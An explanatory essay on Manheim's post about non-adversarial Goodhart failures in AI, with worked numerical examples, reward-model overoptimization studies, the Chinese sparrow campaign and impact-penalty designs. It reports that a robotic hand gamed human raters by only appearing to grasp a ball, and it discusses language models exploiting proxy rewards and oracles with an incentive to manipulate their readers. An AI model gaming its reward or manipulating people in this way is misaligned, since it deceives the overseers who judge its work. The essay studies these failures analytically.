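# David Manheim's "Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks"

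## What does the post claim, and what does it build on?

David Manheim, a researcher who had done policy work on financial markets, posted the essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* in March 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Manheim argues that an AI system can fail badly even when nobody is trying to cheat it, because it optimizes a measurable stand-in for what people want. The title refers to Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that a measure stops working once people use it as a target.

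Sleep trackers are an everyday example. Someone who wants to sleep better buys a wristband that scores each night's sleep, then starts trying to raise the score. The score may well have been a fair guide to sleep until then, but sleep depends on low arousal, and watching and straining raise arousal. Pham (2026), in *Orthosomnia*, describes how pursuing perfect sleep may add to the stress that keeps people awake. Baron and colleagues coined the term "orthosomnia" for this condition in 2017, according to *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*. The wearer sets the target, pursues it and is harmed by it, without a second party gaming the score.

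### Goodhart's law and its vocabulary

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, saw a similar pattern in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed as a law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it as a throwaway line and had no deeper analysis behind it. Marilyn Strathern gave the version most people know in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

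Neither wording explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set out to explain this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and the post takes its terms from their paper. The goal, written G, is what the person or institution using a system wants. The proxy, or metric, written M, is the measurable thing that the system optimizes instead. The regulator is the person, institution or system that chooses actions based on the proxy, such as a central bank, a person with a sleep tracker or an AI. A Goodhart effect is the breakdown of the relationship between proxy and goal when the regulator optimizes the proxy.

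A regulator can optimize by selection or by intervention. Selection means picking among existing states or options by their proxy score, without changing how the system works. A basketball scout who signs the tallest applicants is selecting. Intervention means acting on a variable in the system, which can change how the proxy and the goal relate to each other. Someone with a sleep tracker who goes to bed at nine to raise their sleep score is intervening. Manheim's argument about causal mistakes depends on this distinction.

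### From taxonomy to post

Manheim had been writing about metrics for some time before he applied the idea to AI. *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, his 2016 essay for the blog Ribbonfarm, is mostly about schools, managers and banks, but it already makes the point that the 2018 post emphasizes. A metric reduces a complicated system to one number, and that number carries no information about what causes what. In his example, students' grades in one university statistics course predict their grades in the next, but a department that inflates the first grade doesn't improve what its students know when the second course begins.

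The AI side starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His *Goodhart's Curse* mainly claims that a powerful system optimizing a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy overstates the goal. One of his examples is an auction for an item worth $10 to everyone, where each bidder's estimate is off by a random amount, as likely to be high as low. No bidder is biased, but the winner probably bid too much. Similarly, a system that searches an enormous range of plans for the best score can end up with a plan whose score is wrong, even without malice.

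Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then split the problem into separate mechanisms. His first attempt, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (2017), had three mechanisms, none of them causal. He added the causal mechanism in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which he posted on 30 December. He had left that draft about a fifth written for months, until the first AI Alignment Prize prompted him to finish it. Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano (2018) announced that it had won the $5,000 first prize, out of more than 40 entries.

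Manheim developed the taxonomy into the joint paper, whose first version appeared on 13 March 2018. He and his co-author write there that Goodhart effects matter more as more power is directed at optimizing the proxy, so they consider the subject especially critical for AI. Manheim put the detailed discussion of AI in his post, which was online by 27 March. In a comment under the prize announcement, he said he kept it out of the paper because agreement on these points "proved difficult" and because he wanted the paper to be relevant to people outside AI risk as well.

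The categories have two authors, but the conclusions about AI are Manheim's own. Manheim does not say where he and Garrabrant disagree, but their published writing shows one difference. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of causal failure. He thought that most AI did not act in the kind of environment where the problem arises, and that where it did, the errors were "easily avoided". Manheim came to nearly the opposite view and argues for it in much of the post.

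### The four variants

Garrabrant illustrated all four variants with basketball, in the taxonomy and again in MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of the joint work.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in the proxy. Height is correlated with basketball ability and directly helps players. But according to Garrabrant, the best player was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. A scout who selects only for height gets some ability, but also a lot of height unrelated to ability.

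In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches extreme states where the relationship seen in ordinary states no longer holds. Height usually goes with basketball skill among ordinary people, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, would have struggled to play at all. He grew to 8'11" (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim distinguishes two cases: either the regulator's model omits factors that come to dominate once optimization has gone far enough, or the system enters a regime with different rules.

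In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Garrabrant's example swaps the roles, making height the goal and basketball skill the proxy. Somebody who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall and takes up basketball, which improves their skill but doesn't make them taller. The problem doesn't arise under pure selection, since anyone who looks for skilled players will find tall people.

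Manheim's definition of the causal variant in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* is broader than Garrabrant's. For Garrabrant, pushing on the proxy may fail to move the goal, which wastes effort. Manheim adds that pushing can change the relationship between the proxy and the goal, and so produce perverse effects. He worries that a regulator can therefore end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

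In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals breaks the link. Aspiring professional players might simply lie about their height.

### Why the adversarial case is missing

The post leaves out the adversarial variant, a significant omission because Garrabrant considers it the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Goodhart's own account partly supports this view, since he holds that when the authorities change how they control people, those people usually have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target. Manheim briefly describes two forms of the variant. In the first, an agent may know which metric the regulator will use and exploit that knowledge. In the second, known as the "cobra effect", the regulator pays agents to raise the metric, and they may do so in ways that defeat the goal.

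Manheim calls the adversarial case "arguably more important, but in very different ways". It includes most problems that arise when several AI systems interact, and the problem of specifying in advance a scheme for controlling a superhuman AI. He deferred these problems to a separate paper and a later post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*. The paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), makes it fairly clear why a few extra paragraphs would not have covered them. Each agent has to model the other agents as well as the system, while those agents are also modelling it. Manheim illustrates the difficulty with poker. By his count, going from two players to three multiplies the possible card combinations more than a thousandfold, even before betting is considered.

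Manheim considers the remaining three variants crucial in the short term because he sees them as "particularly critical in preventing accidental superhuman AI, or near-term paperclipping". He doesn't define "paperclipping", but LessWrong readers would have recognised it. It refers to a thought experiment, made well known by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including what people need to live. The AI does this without any hostility towards people, because it is very good at pursuing a goal that doesn't take them into account.

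Manheim presumably uses "near-term" to mean that this scenario could happen sooner, with a system not far beyond those of 2018 pursuing some metric hard enough to do serious damage, even though nobody set out to build anything superhuman. He does not explain why the non-adversarial failures would come first. The most likely reason is that they require only one system with one imperfect metric, whereas the topics he deferred mostly involve several capable AI systems or one that is already superhuman.

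### The six conclusions

The post's argument runs through six numbered conclusions. In plain words, they are:

1. Do not let a system optimize a fixed metric without limits.
2. When a system searches for better options, do not let it move too far too fast. Check the results against something outside the system first, especially when it is entering territory that its data did not cover.
3. Working out what causes what takes a great deal of computation and a great deal of data, and building AI will not change that.
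4. Getting an intervention slightly wrong can sometimes have terrible effects, and these may become obvious only after long delays.
5. Expect causal mistakes to appear when early AI systems are fully deployed, and do not expect limited testing to reveal them beforehand.
6. Designing an AI to prefer plans that change the world little beyond its task (impact minimization) does not seem likely to fix causal mistakes.

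Conclusions 1 and 2 address regressional and extremal failure. Manheim regards both as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid, because the field already knows what to worry about, though he does not say avoiding them will be easy. He thinks much of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, was already directed at these problems.

The other four conclusions concern causality, where he thinks caution helps much less. Conclusion 5 rests on the claim that the problem had stayed hidden for two reasons. People typically used their own understanding of cause and effect to choose which actions were available to the systems deployed at the time, and researchers' toy test environments were very well specified. Conclusion 6 rests on the point that an AI estimating its own impact would use the same causal model that led it to the bad decision.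 If the model is wrong about what an action will do, the impact estimate will be wrong too.

Manheim believes that conclusions 1 to 4 restate claims that people in AI safety already understand well, and that 5 and 6 are less well appreciated. He reached the conclusions after considerable thought, but offers them all as "provisional and open to revision based on new arguments". He does not think most of the issues are new, but he hopes to add a useful framing and a clearer view of why causal mistakes by an AI that acts in the world are a harder problem than people normally recognise.

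Manheim also admits in passing that he was not very familiar with the various threads of AI safety research, and so might be wrong to think that they neglected causality. This weakens his claim that conclusions 5 and 6 were underappreciated. It weakens the conclusions themselves much less, because whether impact minimization can catch a causal mistake does not depend on how many researchers had already noticed the problem.

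## Can caution prevent over-optimization of a proxy?

Manheim thinks people should be able to avoid the harm from regressional and extremal failure. In some small calculations, regressional error alone mostly leads to disappointment, while extremal failure can leave the regulator worse off than before it started.

### Regressional error in numbers

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case as M = G + noise. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A regulator picks an option that scores 4 on the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a formula for how good such an option is on average. When both means are zero, it reads:

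expected G = M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

Here that gives 4 × 1/2 = 2. Half the variance in the proxy comes from noise, so on average half of a high score is noise. With a better proxy, whose noise has variance 0.25, the expected goal value is 4 × 1/1.25 = 3.2.

The shortfall grows as the regulator selects for higher scores. With the first proxy, an option that scores 8 has an expected goal value of 4, so the gap has doubled. But the expected goal value still rises by half a unit for every unit of score, so a regulator that knows nothing else about its options should take the one with the highest score, even though it can expect to get less than the score suggests.

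This depends on how the error is distributed. A normal distribution has light tails, so very large errors almost never occur. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, because the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. If a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error add up to an enormous score, the error almost certainly accounts for most of it.

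*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when a regulator accepts only options above some proxy score and keeps raising that threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the goal and its tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, the expected goal value of the accepted options returns to the average for all options, so extreme selection does no better than picking at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the expected goal value rises without limit, provided the goal has no upper bound.

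It also matters whether the error is independent of the goal. In another of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of the goal, but only mediocre options have any error at all. Almost every option that scores above a very high threshold on the proxy is then a mediocre one with a large positive error, even though the errors have light tails.

### Extremal failure in numbers

In model insufficiency, the regulator has learned a simplified relationship that is nearly right in the range it has seen. Suppose the proxy is x and the goal is x − 0.1x². When x is small, the squared term is so small that a regulator with slightly noisy data could easily miss it.

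| x (the proxy) | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | −20 |

The goal peaks at x = 5. At x = 10 the regulator has lost everything it gained, and at x = 20 it is far worse off than if it had done nothing. The proxy rises steadily throughout, so a regulator that watches only the proxy sees no sign of trouble.

More data or a more flexible model could in principle reveal the squared term, because the same rule holds everywhere. In a change of regime, the rule differs beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples with wind. In the first, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, which changes the relationship between measured wind speed and damage. In the second, there is no measurement error, but wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary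 layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so someone could learn the relationship near the ground perfectly and still be wrong about wind higher up.

### The remedies, and what they can do

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim calls regressional Goodhart "an unavoidable phenomenon" and then explains how to avoid the problems it causes. These claims are compatible because regressional Goodhart is only the gap between proxy and goal, and the harm depends on how the regulator responds to that gap. Take the option that scores 4 and has an expected goal of 2, and suppose it costs 3. A regulator that trusts the score expects to gain 1, so it takes the option and loses 1 on average. A regulator that knows about the gap turns the option down, even though the gap is the same size.

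Manheim also says the effect is unavoidable when a system optimizes without constraint, using a fixed metric that is imperfectly correlated with the goal. In Conclusion 1, he tells designers not to create that situation, and each of his remedies changes part of it.

Some cautious approaches limit how hard the system optimizes. A satisficing system looks for an option that is good enough and then stops. In the table, a system that stops at a score of 3 reaches a goal value of 2.1, while one that continues to 20 ends at −20. A low-impact system would keep x close to its starting value. People can stop a stoppable system when they see things going wrong, and if they do so before x reaches 10, they are still better off than at the start.

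Manheim also suggests letting the metric change, through human oversight or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward signal). People would judge the results as the system encounters new situations and correct the proxy accordingly. He adds that designers should have other ways to keep a system safe as it scales up.

Conclusion 2 is about how fast the regulator moves. If it moves from x = 1 to x = 3 and then measures the goal independently, it finds that the shortfall has grown from 0.1 to 0.9, which is a clear warning before the peak. A regulator that goes straight from 1 to 20 gets this warning only after passing the peak.

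Setting a limit in advance is harder than the table suggests, because the table shows where the peak is. A commenter under *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an example. Someone's real goal is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so they have never noticed that it matters and they maximize x. They start at x = 2, where the goal is 22. They don't know that x and y draw on one pool of 20 units. Raising x to 10 uses up the slack and brings the goal to 30, but after that each unit added to x takes one away from y. At x = 20 the goal is 20, lower than at the start. They can't work out from x where to stop, because that depends on how much slack the pool had at the start. With no slack they should not raise x at all, and with an unlimited pool they should keep raising it indefinitely.

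I expect outside checks to prevent over-optimization better than any fixed limit, because a check measures the goal. Checks are weaker against a change of regime, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal may hold perfectly up to the boundary, and a check then finds no problem until the system has crossed it. The step that crosses the boundary therefore has to be small enough to undo.

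### Does regressional Goodhart count?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a LessWrong post, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an example of Goodhart's law. Neither Strathern's wording of the law nor Goodhart's own fits a case where average basketball ability keeps rising with height. Height was a decent but imperfect guide to ability before a scout began to select on it, and it remains one among the very tall. If "regressional Goodhart" only means that nobody can perfectly optimize what they can't perfectly measure, that seems obvious. The post would reserve the name "Goodhart" for failures beyond this irreducible error, though it allows that people may underestimate how large the error is at the extremes.

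Manheim replied on 25 December 2019, mostly with suggested reading. He wrote that much of his later work "either admits your points, or addresses them", and suggested that a newer, unfinished series of his might clarify the difference between regressional and extremal cases. In a comment under *All I know is Goodhart*, he had already conceded that the regressional claim is broader than what Goodhart meant, and called it more fundamentally unavoidable.

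The calculation with normal noise supports the objection, since each extra unit of the proxy brings, on average, half a unit of the goal at any score. Ordinary regressional error is therefore a reason to discount a high score, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for one. Conclusion 1 still holds, but the argument for it has to depend on heavy-tailed errors and extremal failure.

### When maximizing the proxy is right

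Stuart Armstrong (2019) goes further in *When Goodharting is optimal*, arguing that pursuing an imperfect proxy without restraint is sometimes the best policy. He imagines a robot that can move between a left square and a right square by crossing a middle one. It earns a reward of 1 for each turn it spends in the correct square, but it can't find out which one that is. It gives the left square a 50.1% probability of being correct and the right square 49.9%. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, for an average reward of 0.501 per turn. If it divided its time equally between left and right, it would average slightly less than 0.5, because it earns nothing while crossing the middle.

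This feels wrong, because a tiny difference in probability makes the right square irrelevant. But someone who cared only about the right square would have agreed to the policy before learning the probabilities, since each square was equally likely to have the higher one.

Armstrong thinks people fear such policies because real cases don't meet the conditions that make this example safe. The true goal may be missing from the system's list of candidates, or may get too low a probability because it is complicated. Some candidates may be much easier to score highly on than others. Most things people value also have diminishing returns, so twice as much friendship with no fun is worse than some of each. When Armstrong adds even mild diminishing returns to the example, the robot keeps going back to both squares.

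Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out another condition in a comment, that the robot can't learn anything more about its true reward. If it could, Shah wrote, optimizing its current best guess would almost always be worse, and Armstrong agreed. This leaves little conflict with Manheim, whose second group of remedies assumes that people can keep correcting the metric.

Issue 85 of the newsletter, dated 5 February 2020, links to both Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* and Manheim's post, while issues 82 and 83 link only to Armstrong's. The newsletter therefore probably pointed readers to Manheim's post in its summary of Armstrong's.

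### Evidence from language models

Researchers later found a way to measure over-optimization using language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimize a language model to score well on it. The reward model is the proxy, and human preference is the goal.

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on such labels. They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers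 score higher on the proxy.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. These curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

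The numbers α and β depend on the proxy model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve is x − 0.1x², the formula used in the table. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

They also interpreted the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. Simple regressional error can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of the fall, the β term, to extremal failure: the answers move away from those the proxy model was trained on, and its scores become less reliable. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, but only up to a point outside it. They attribute the α term to regressional error, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it separately, and causal failure would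 have looked much like regressional failure in their data.

Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. The open reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, appeared to have light tails. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not have produced the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the errors depend on quality, and that answers that exploit the proxy also tend to be bad.

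### Which remedies have worked?

More data and larger reward models help. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, both raised the gold score, although proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

To limit optimization, developers also commonly penalize a model for moving far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score despite the penalty, while hardly moving from its starting point and without getting any better. Capping the reward prevents this but can create a new mismatch. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

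Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to calculate the effect of collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model several times during training. With k rounds, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The α term stays the same, so revising the metric in this way reduces extremal failure but not regressional error. Manheim had proposed the remedy mainly for regressional effects. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant between rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

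Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fits those results too. Answer length is one obvious way to exploit the metric, but correcting for it did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

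The most recent work gives developers a rule for when to stop optimizing. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in a simplified model that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log C, K), where C is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log C, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles the amount of optimization the data can support, and raises the achievable improvement by around 40%.

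They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the main test. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the predicted curve for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general finding that returns to more data diminish very quickly.

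Aouad and colleagues also cite evidence for combining several reward models and for scoring answers pessimistically where the reward model is uncertain. Both remedies apply Manheim's advice about unfamiliar territory. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom they cite, state in their paper's title that combined models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

### How well defined is the problem?

Manheim wrote of extremal failure that "it's not easy, but it's a well defined problem". That description has held up well for reward models. In 2018 the taxonomy had only toy formulas, but researchers can now produce over-optimization on demand, predict its course and estimate how much optimization a given dataset will support.

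But these experiments are well defined partly because the researchers chose the goal. They could see the gold score fall because they had a gold model to compute it. Developers who optimize for what people want have no such score, only more human judgements, which are also a proxy. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human raters, who served as the outside check, approved of what it did.

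## Why are causal mistakes harder to avoid?

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's action changes how the proxy relates to the goal, so evidence from before the action can be a poor guide to what happens afterward.

### Three ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention that do this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

A regulator can act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. In the paper's example, a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which raises students' scores on two different tests. Call the skill X, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the goal score G and the proxy score M each equal X plus independent noise of variance 0.25. Each score then has variance 1.25, and their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A student who scores 4 on M can expect 3.2 on G. Now suppose the teacher brings everyone's skill to exactly 3. Both scores now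 average 3, up from 0, but only noise separates one student from another, so the correlation is zero. A student can expect 3 on G whether they score 2 or 4 on M. The training worked, but it causes a problem if someone keeps using M to choose students.

A regulator can also act on an intermediary between the goal and the metric. Suppose a hospital wants its patients free of infection and tracks their thermometer readings. Infection raises body temperature, which raises the reading. A drug that only lowers fever improves the reading but doesn't treat the infection.

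In metric manipulation, the regulator changes the proxy directly, as when a nurse cools the thermometer. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters the grades.

Manheim separates these mistakes from cases where the regulator has the wrong causal picture but only selects among options. Suppose a scout believes that M measures G directly, with noise of variance 0.25, and has overlooked an intermediary that adds another 0.25. If G has mean 0 and variance 1, an option that scores 4 is worth about 2.7 on average, while the scout expects 3.2. This is ordinary regressional error, only larger. If the overlooked factor behaves differently at extreme values, the result is extremal failure. Manheim considers such mistakes no more worrying than other over-optimization, because the same precautions work.

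The paper and the post seem to disagree about whether causal Goodhart involves a mistake. According to the paper, it doesn't require "an incorrect understanding of the relationships". In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim calls it "always a mistake of understanding". The paper's windmill example suggests how to reconcile them. Many windmills in one area slow the wind, so the wind speeds measured beforehand no longer apply, however well the developer understands wind. But a developer who sees this coming can build fewer windmills or spread them out, so only one who doesn't will lose money. The relationship between a metric and its goal can therefore break without any misunderstanding, but the harm Manheim worries about usually requires one.

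### The sparrow campaign

Manheim's example of a harmful intervention is China's campaign against sparrows. It supports Conclusion 4, that slightly wrong interventions can have terrible and delayed effects. Farmers had told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate grain, and he put them on a list of four pests to eradicate. But sparrows also eat insects that damage crops. The example doesn't fit neatly into any of the paper's three cases, since metric manipulation applies when the intervention leaves everything else unchanged, and removing the sparrows did not. It does fit the post's broader idea of an action with perverse effects.

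Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the damage in *Campaigning for Extinction*. Officials had exaggerated harvests at the time, so the researchers used local county records to compare counties more and less suitable for sparrows. Before the campaign began in 1958, harvests in the two groups had not been diverging in a way that would explain the later losses. Afterward, each standard deviation of extra suitability was associated with a 5.3% larger fall in rice output and an 8.7% larger fall in wheat. The researchers attribute about a fifth of the output lost during the famine of 1959–1961, and 1.95 million deaths, to the loss of the sparrows.

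The death toll is a rough calculation because it assumes that effects scale linearly, and the mortality estimates are less stable than the harvest estimates. The toll also reflects the state's decision to raise grain quotas in the counties where harvests were falling, probably because it expected those counties to gain most from having no sparrows. Frank and colleagues think the sparrow killing alone would probably not have caused all these deaths.

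Manheim remarks sarcastically that intellectuals never apologize for "accidentally starving and killing 5% of their population", and mentions the bird killing two sentences later. Five per cent is a fair figure for the whole famine, since estimates of its toll range from 16.5 to 45 million people, or roughly 2.6% to 7.1% of the population. But the deaths attributed to the campaign to kill sparrows come to 0.3% of the population, so 5% would be about sixteen times too high for the campaign alone.

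The history supports Conclusion 4 on severity, and partly on delay. Insect outbreaks were obvious by 1959, but in 1960 a vice premier was still praising the campaign for steadily growing yields. Mao dropped sparrows from the list that March, when few were left, and harvests recovered only around 1964 or 1965. The history is a weaker example of a hidden causal link, because some people knew about the insects and the people in charge didn't listen. Chinese biologists had objected before the campaign started, and one of them, Zhu Xi, cited a similar Prussian attempt in 1744 that ended in pest outbreaks.

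### How hard is it to learn what causes what?

Manheim's Conclusion 3 is that causal inference takes a great deal of computation and data, and that building AI won't fix this. His first reason is that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. His second is that even randomized trials don't reveal causal structure well unless they test every combination of conditions.

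A commenter asked in what sense causal discovery is NP-hard. Manheim linked to a paper on decisions where causality is unclear and added that computational complexity was not his area.

A well-known result is close to his claim. Bayesian networks are diagrams of arrows between variables. In *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012) proved that finding the simplest network that reproduces a given set of probabilities is NP-hard, even if the learner gets instant, perfect answers about which variables are independent of each other.

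But the simplest network may not be the causal one. If two variables share a hidden cause, a Bayesian network of the observed variables has to reproduce its effect with ordinary arrows, and choosing among the ways to do this makes the problem hard. A causal diagram can mark the hidden cause with a two-headed arrow. Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*, proved that if each of N variables has at most k neighbours in the diagram, the number of independence tests grows no faster than N to the power 2(k + 2). For 20 variables with up to three neighbours each, that bound is on the order of ten trillion tests. The method is efficient in the sense that the bound is polynomial in N for a fixed k, but it can still require a very large number of tests, and it can leave the direction of some arrows undetermined.

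The claim about trials is too strong if it is about finding causal structure. Sixteen variables with two values each have 65,536 combinations, but five experiments are enough to find every causal relation among them. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) showed in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables. If the experimenter can randomize only one variable at a time, it takes N − 1 experiments, or fifteen for sixteen variables.

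The method works because randomizing a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. If an experimenter randomizes A and leaves B alone, any remaining association means A affects B. The experimenter can separate every pair within four experiments by randomizing a different half of the variables each time. A fifth experiment, with no intervention, settles the pairs that are still ambiguous.

This result assumes that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the data. It also assumes enough data to identify every independence correctly, and Eberhardt and colleagues warn that their bounds ignore statistical error. An experiment that randomizes eight two-valued variables at once spreads its subjects over 256 combinations, so some of the burden Manheim had in mind remains as a need for more subjects. Researchers can also know that A affects B without knowing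 whether the effect depends on C, which is the usual reason for testing combinations. The assumption of no feedback loops fails for sparrows and insects, since the birds reduce the number of insects and the insects feed the birds' young.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that no agent, however capable, can do nearly as well as possible across a large enough range of changes to its environment without having learned an approximate causal model of it. The proof recovers the model from the agent's behaviour by varying the environment, finding the points where the agent's best decision switches, and working out the causal relations from those points. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how that treatment affects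 the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

This is partly encouraging, because an AI that was robust in this sense would know about the insects. But the theorem doesn't make that knowledge easier to get. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data doesn't determine the causal structure, the agent can't learn it and so can't be robust. Their proof also leaves out decisions that affect the environment, the kind that matter for causal Goodhart. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such decisions, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending it in 2025.

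Conclusion 3's claim about data is more convincing than its claim about computation. Whether the computation is prohibitive depends on the problem. Faster computers can't determine the causal direction from data that fit both directions equally well, although an AI could help by designing better experiments.

### Would a low-impact AI spare the sparrows?

Impact minimization doesn't seem likely to fix causal mistakes (conclusion 6). Suppose sparrows eat 10 units of grain a year and prevent insects from eating another 40. Killing all the sparrows changes the harvest by 10 − 40 = −30 units. An AI whose model leaves out the insects predicts a gain of 10 and no harm.

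Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most such proposals in one general form:

score = task reward − λ × impact

Impact is the distance between the state the AI brings about and a baseline, such as the state if it had done nothing. λ is the weight given to that distance. If impact means predicted harm, the sparrow plan scores 10 − λ × 0 = 10. No value of λ helps, because the estimate of harm comes from the same model that left out the insects. Manheim makes this argument, and it is correct for this kind of penalty.

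However, a designer can penalize any large change, harmful or not. If the loss of all sparrows counts as 100 units of impact and λ is 0.2, the penalty is 20. The plan then scores 10 − 20 = −10, and the AI leaves the birds alone. It only has to predict that the plan would leave no sparrows, so it doesn't need to know about insects. Researchers had a working version of this idea within months of Manheim's post. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes a penalty for making states of the world unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable. Killing every sparrow would make all states with sparrows unreachable, so it would carry a heavy penalty.

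This is a good reply, and it means Conclusion 6 is too broad. The AI has to correctly forecast the change that the penalty is based on, but it can be wrong about what follows from that change. The reply fails when the visible change is small and the hidden effect is large. If an AI releases a little of some chemical and wrongly expects it to break down within a day, a penalty on large changes will barely penalize the plan. Lindner and colleagues call the ability to predict consequences fundamental to minimizing side effects. They add that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, for example when the AI is driving a car on a highway.

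Setting λ is also difficult. If it is too high, the AI does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty doesn't protect anything. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes starting with a very high λ and lowering it until the AI completes its task. This could go badly with sparrows if the penalty is proportional to the share killed, f. The plan then scores f × (10 − 100λ), so the AI kills no sparrows when λ is above 0.1 and all of them when it is just below. A penalty that grows with the square of f works better. At λ = 0.5, the AI's best choice is to kill a tenth of the sparrows, and people can then measure the harvest before lowering λ further.

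### Do oracles escape the problem?

Manheim writes that the only way to avoid causal mistakes is to use oracle AIs, which only answer questions. In a comment under the prize announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues, he repeated that only oracles can resolve these problems, but doubted that the designs in a recent paper on oracles would be enough. That paper is about oracles that have an incentive to manipulate people through their answers. One of its designs removes the incentive by having the oracle answer as if nobody would read the answer.

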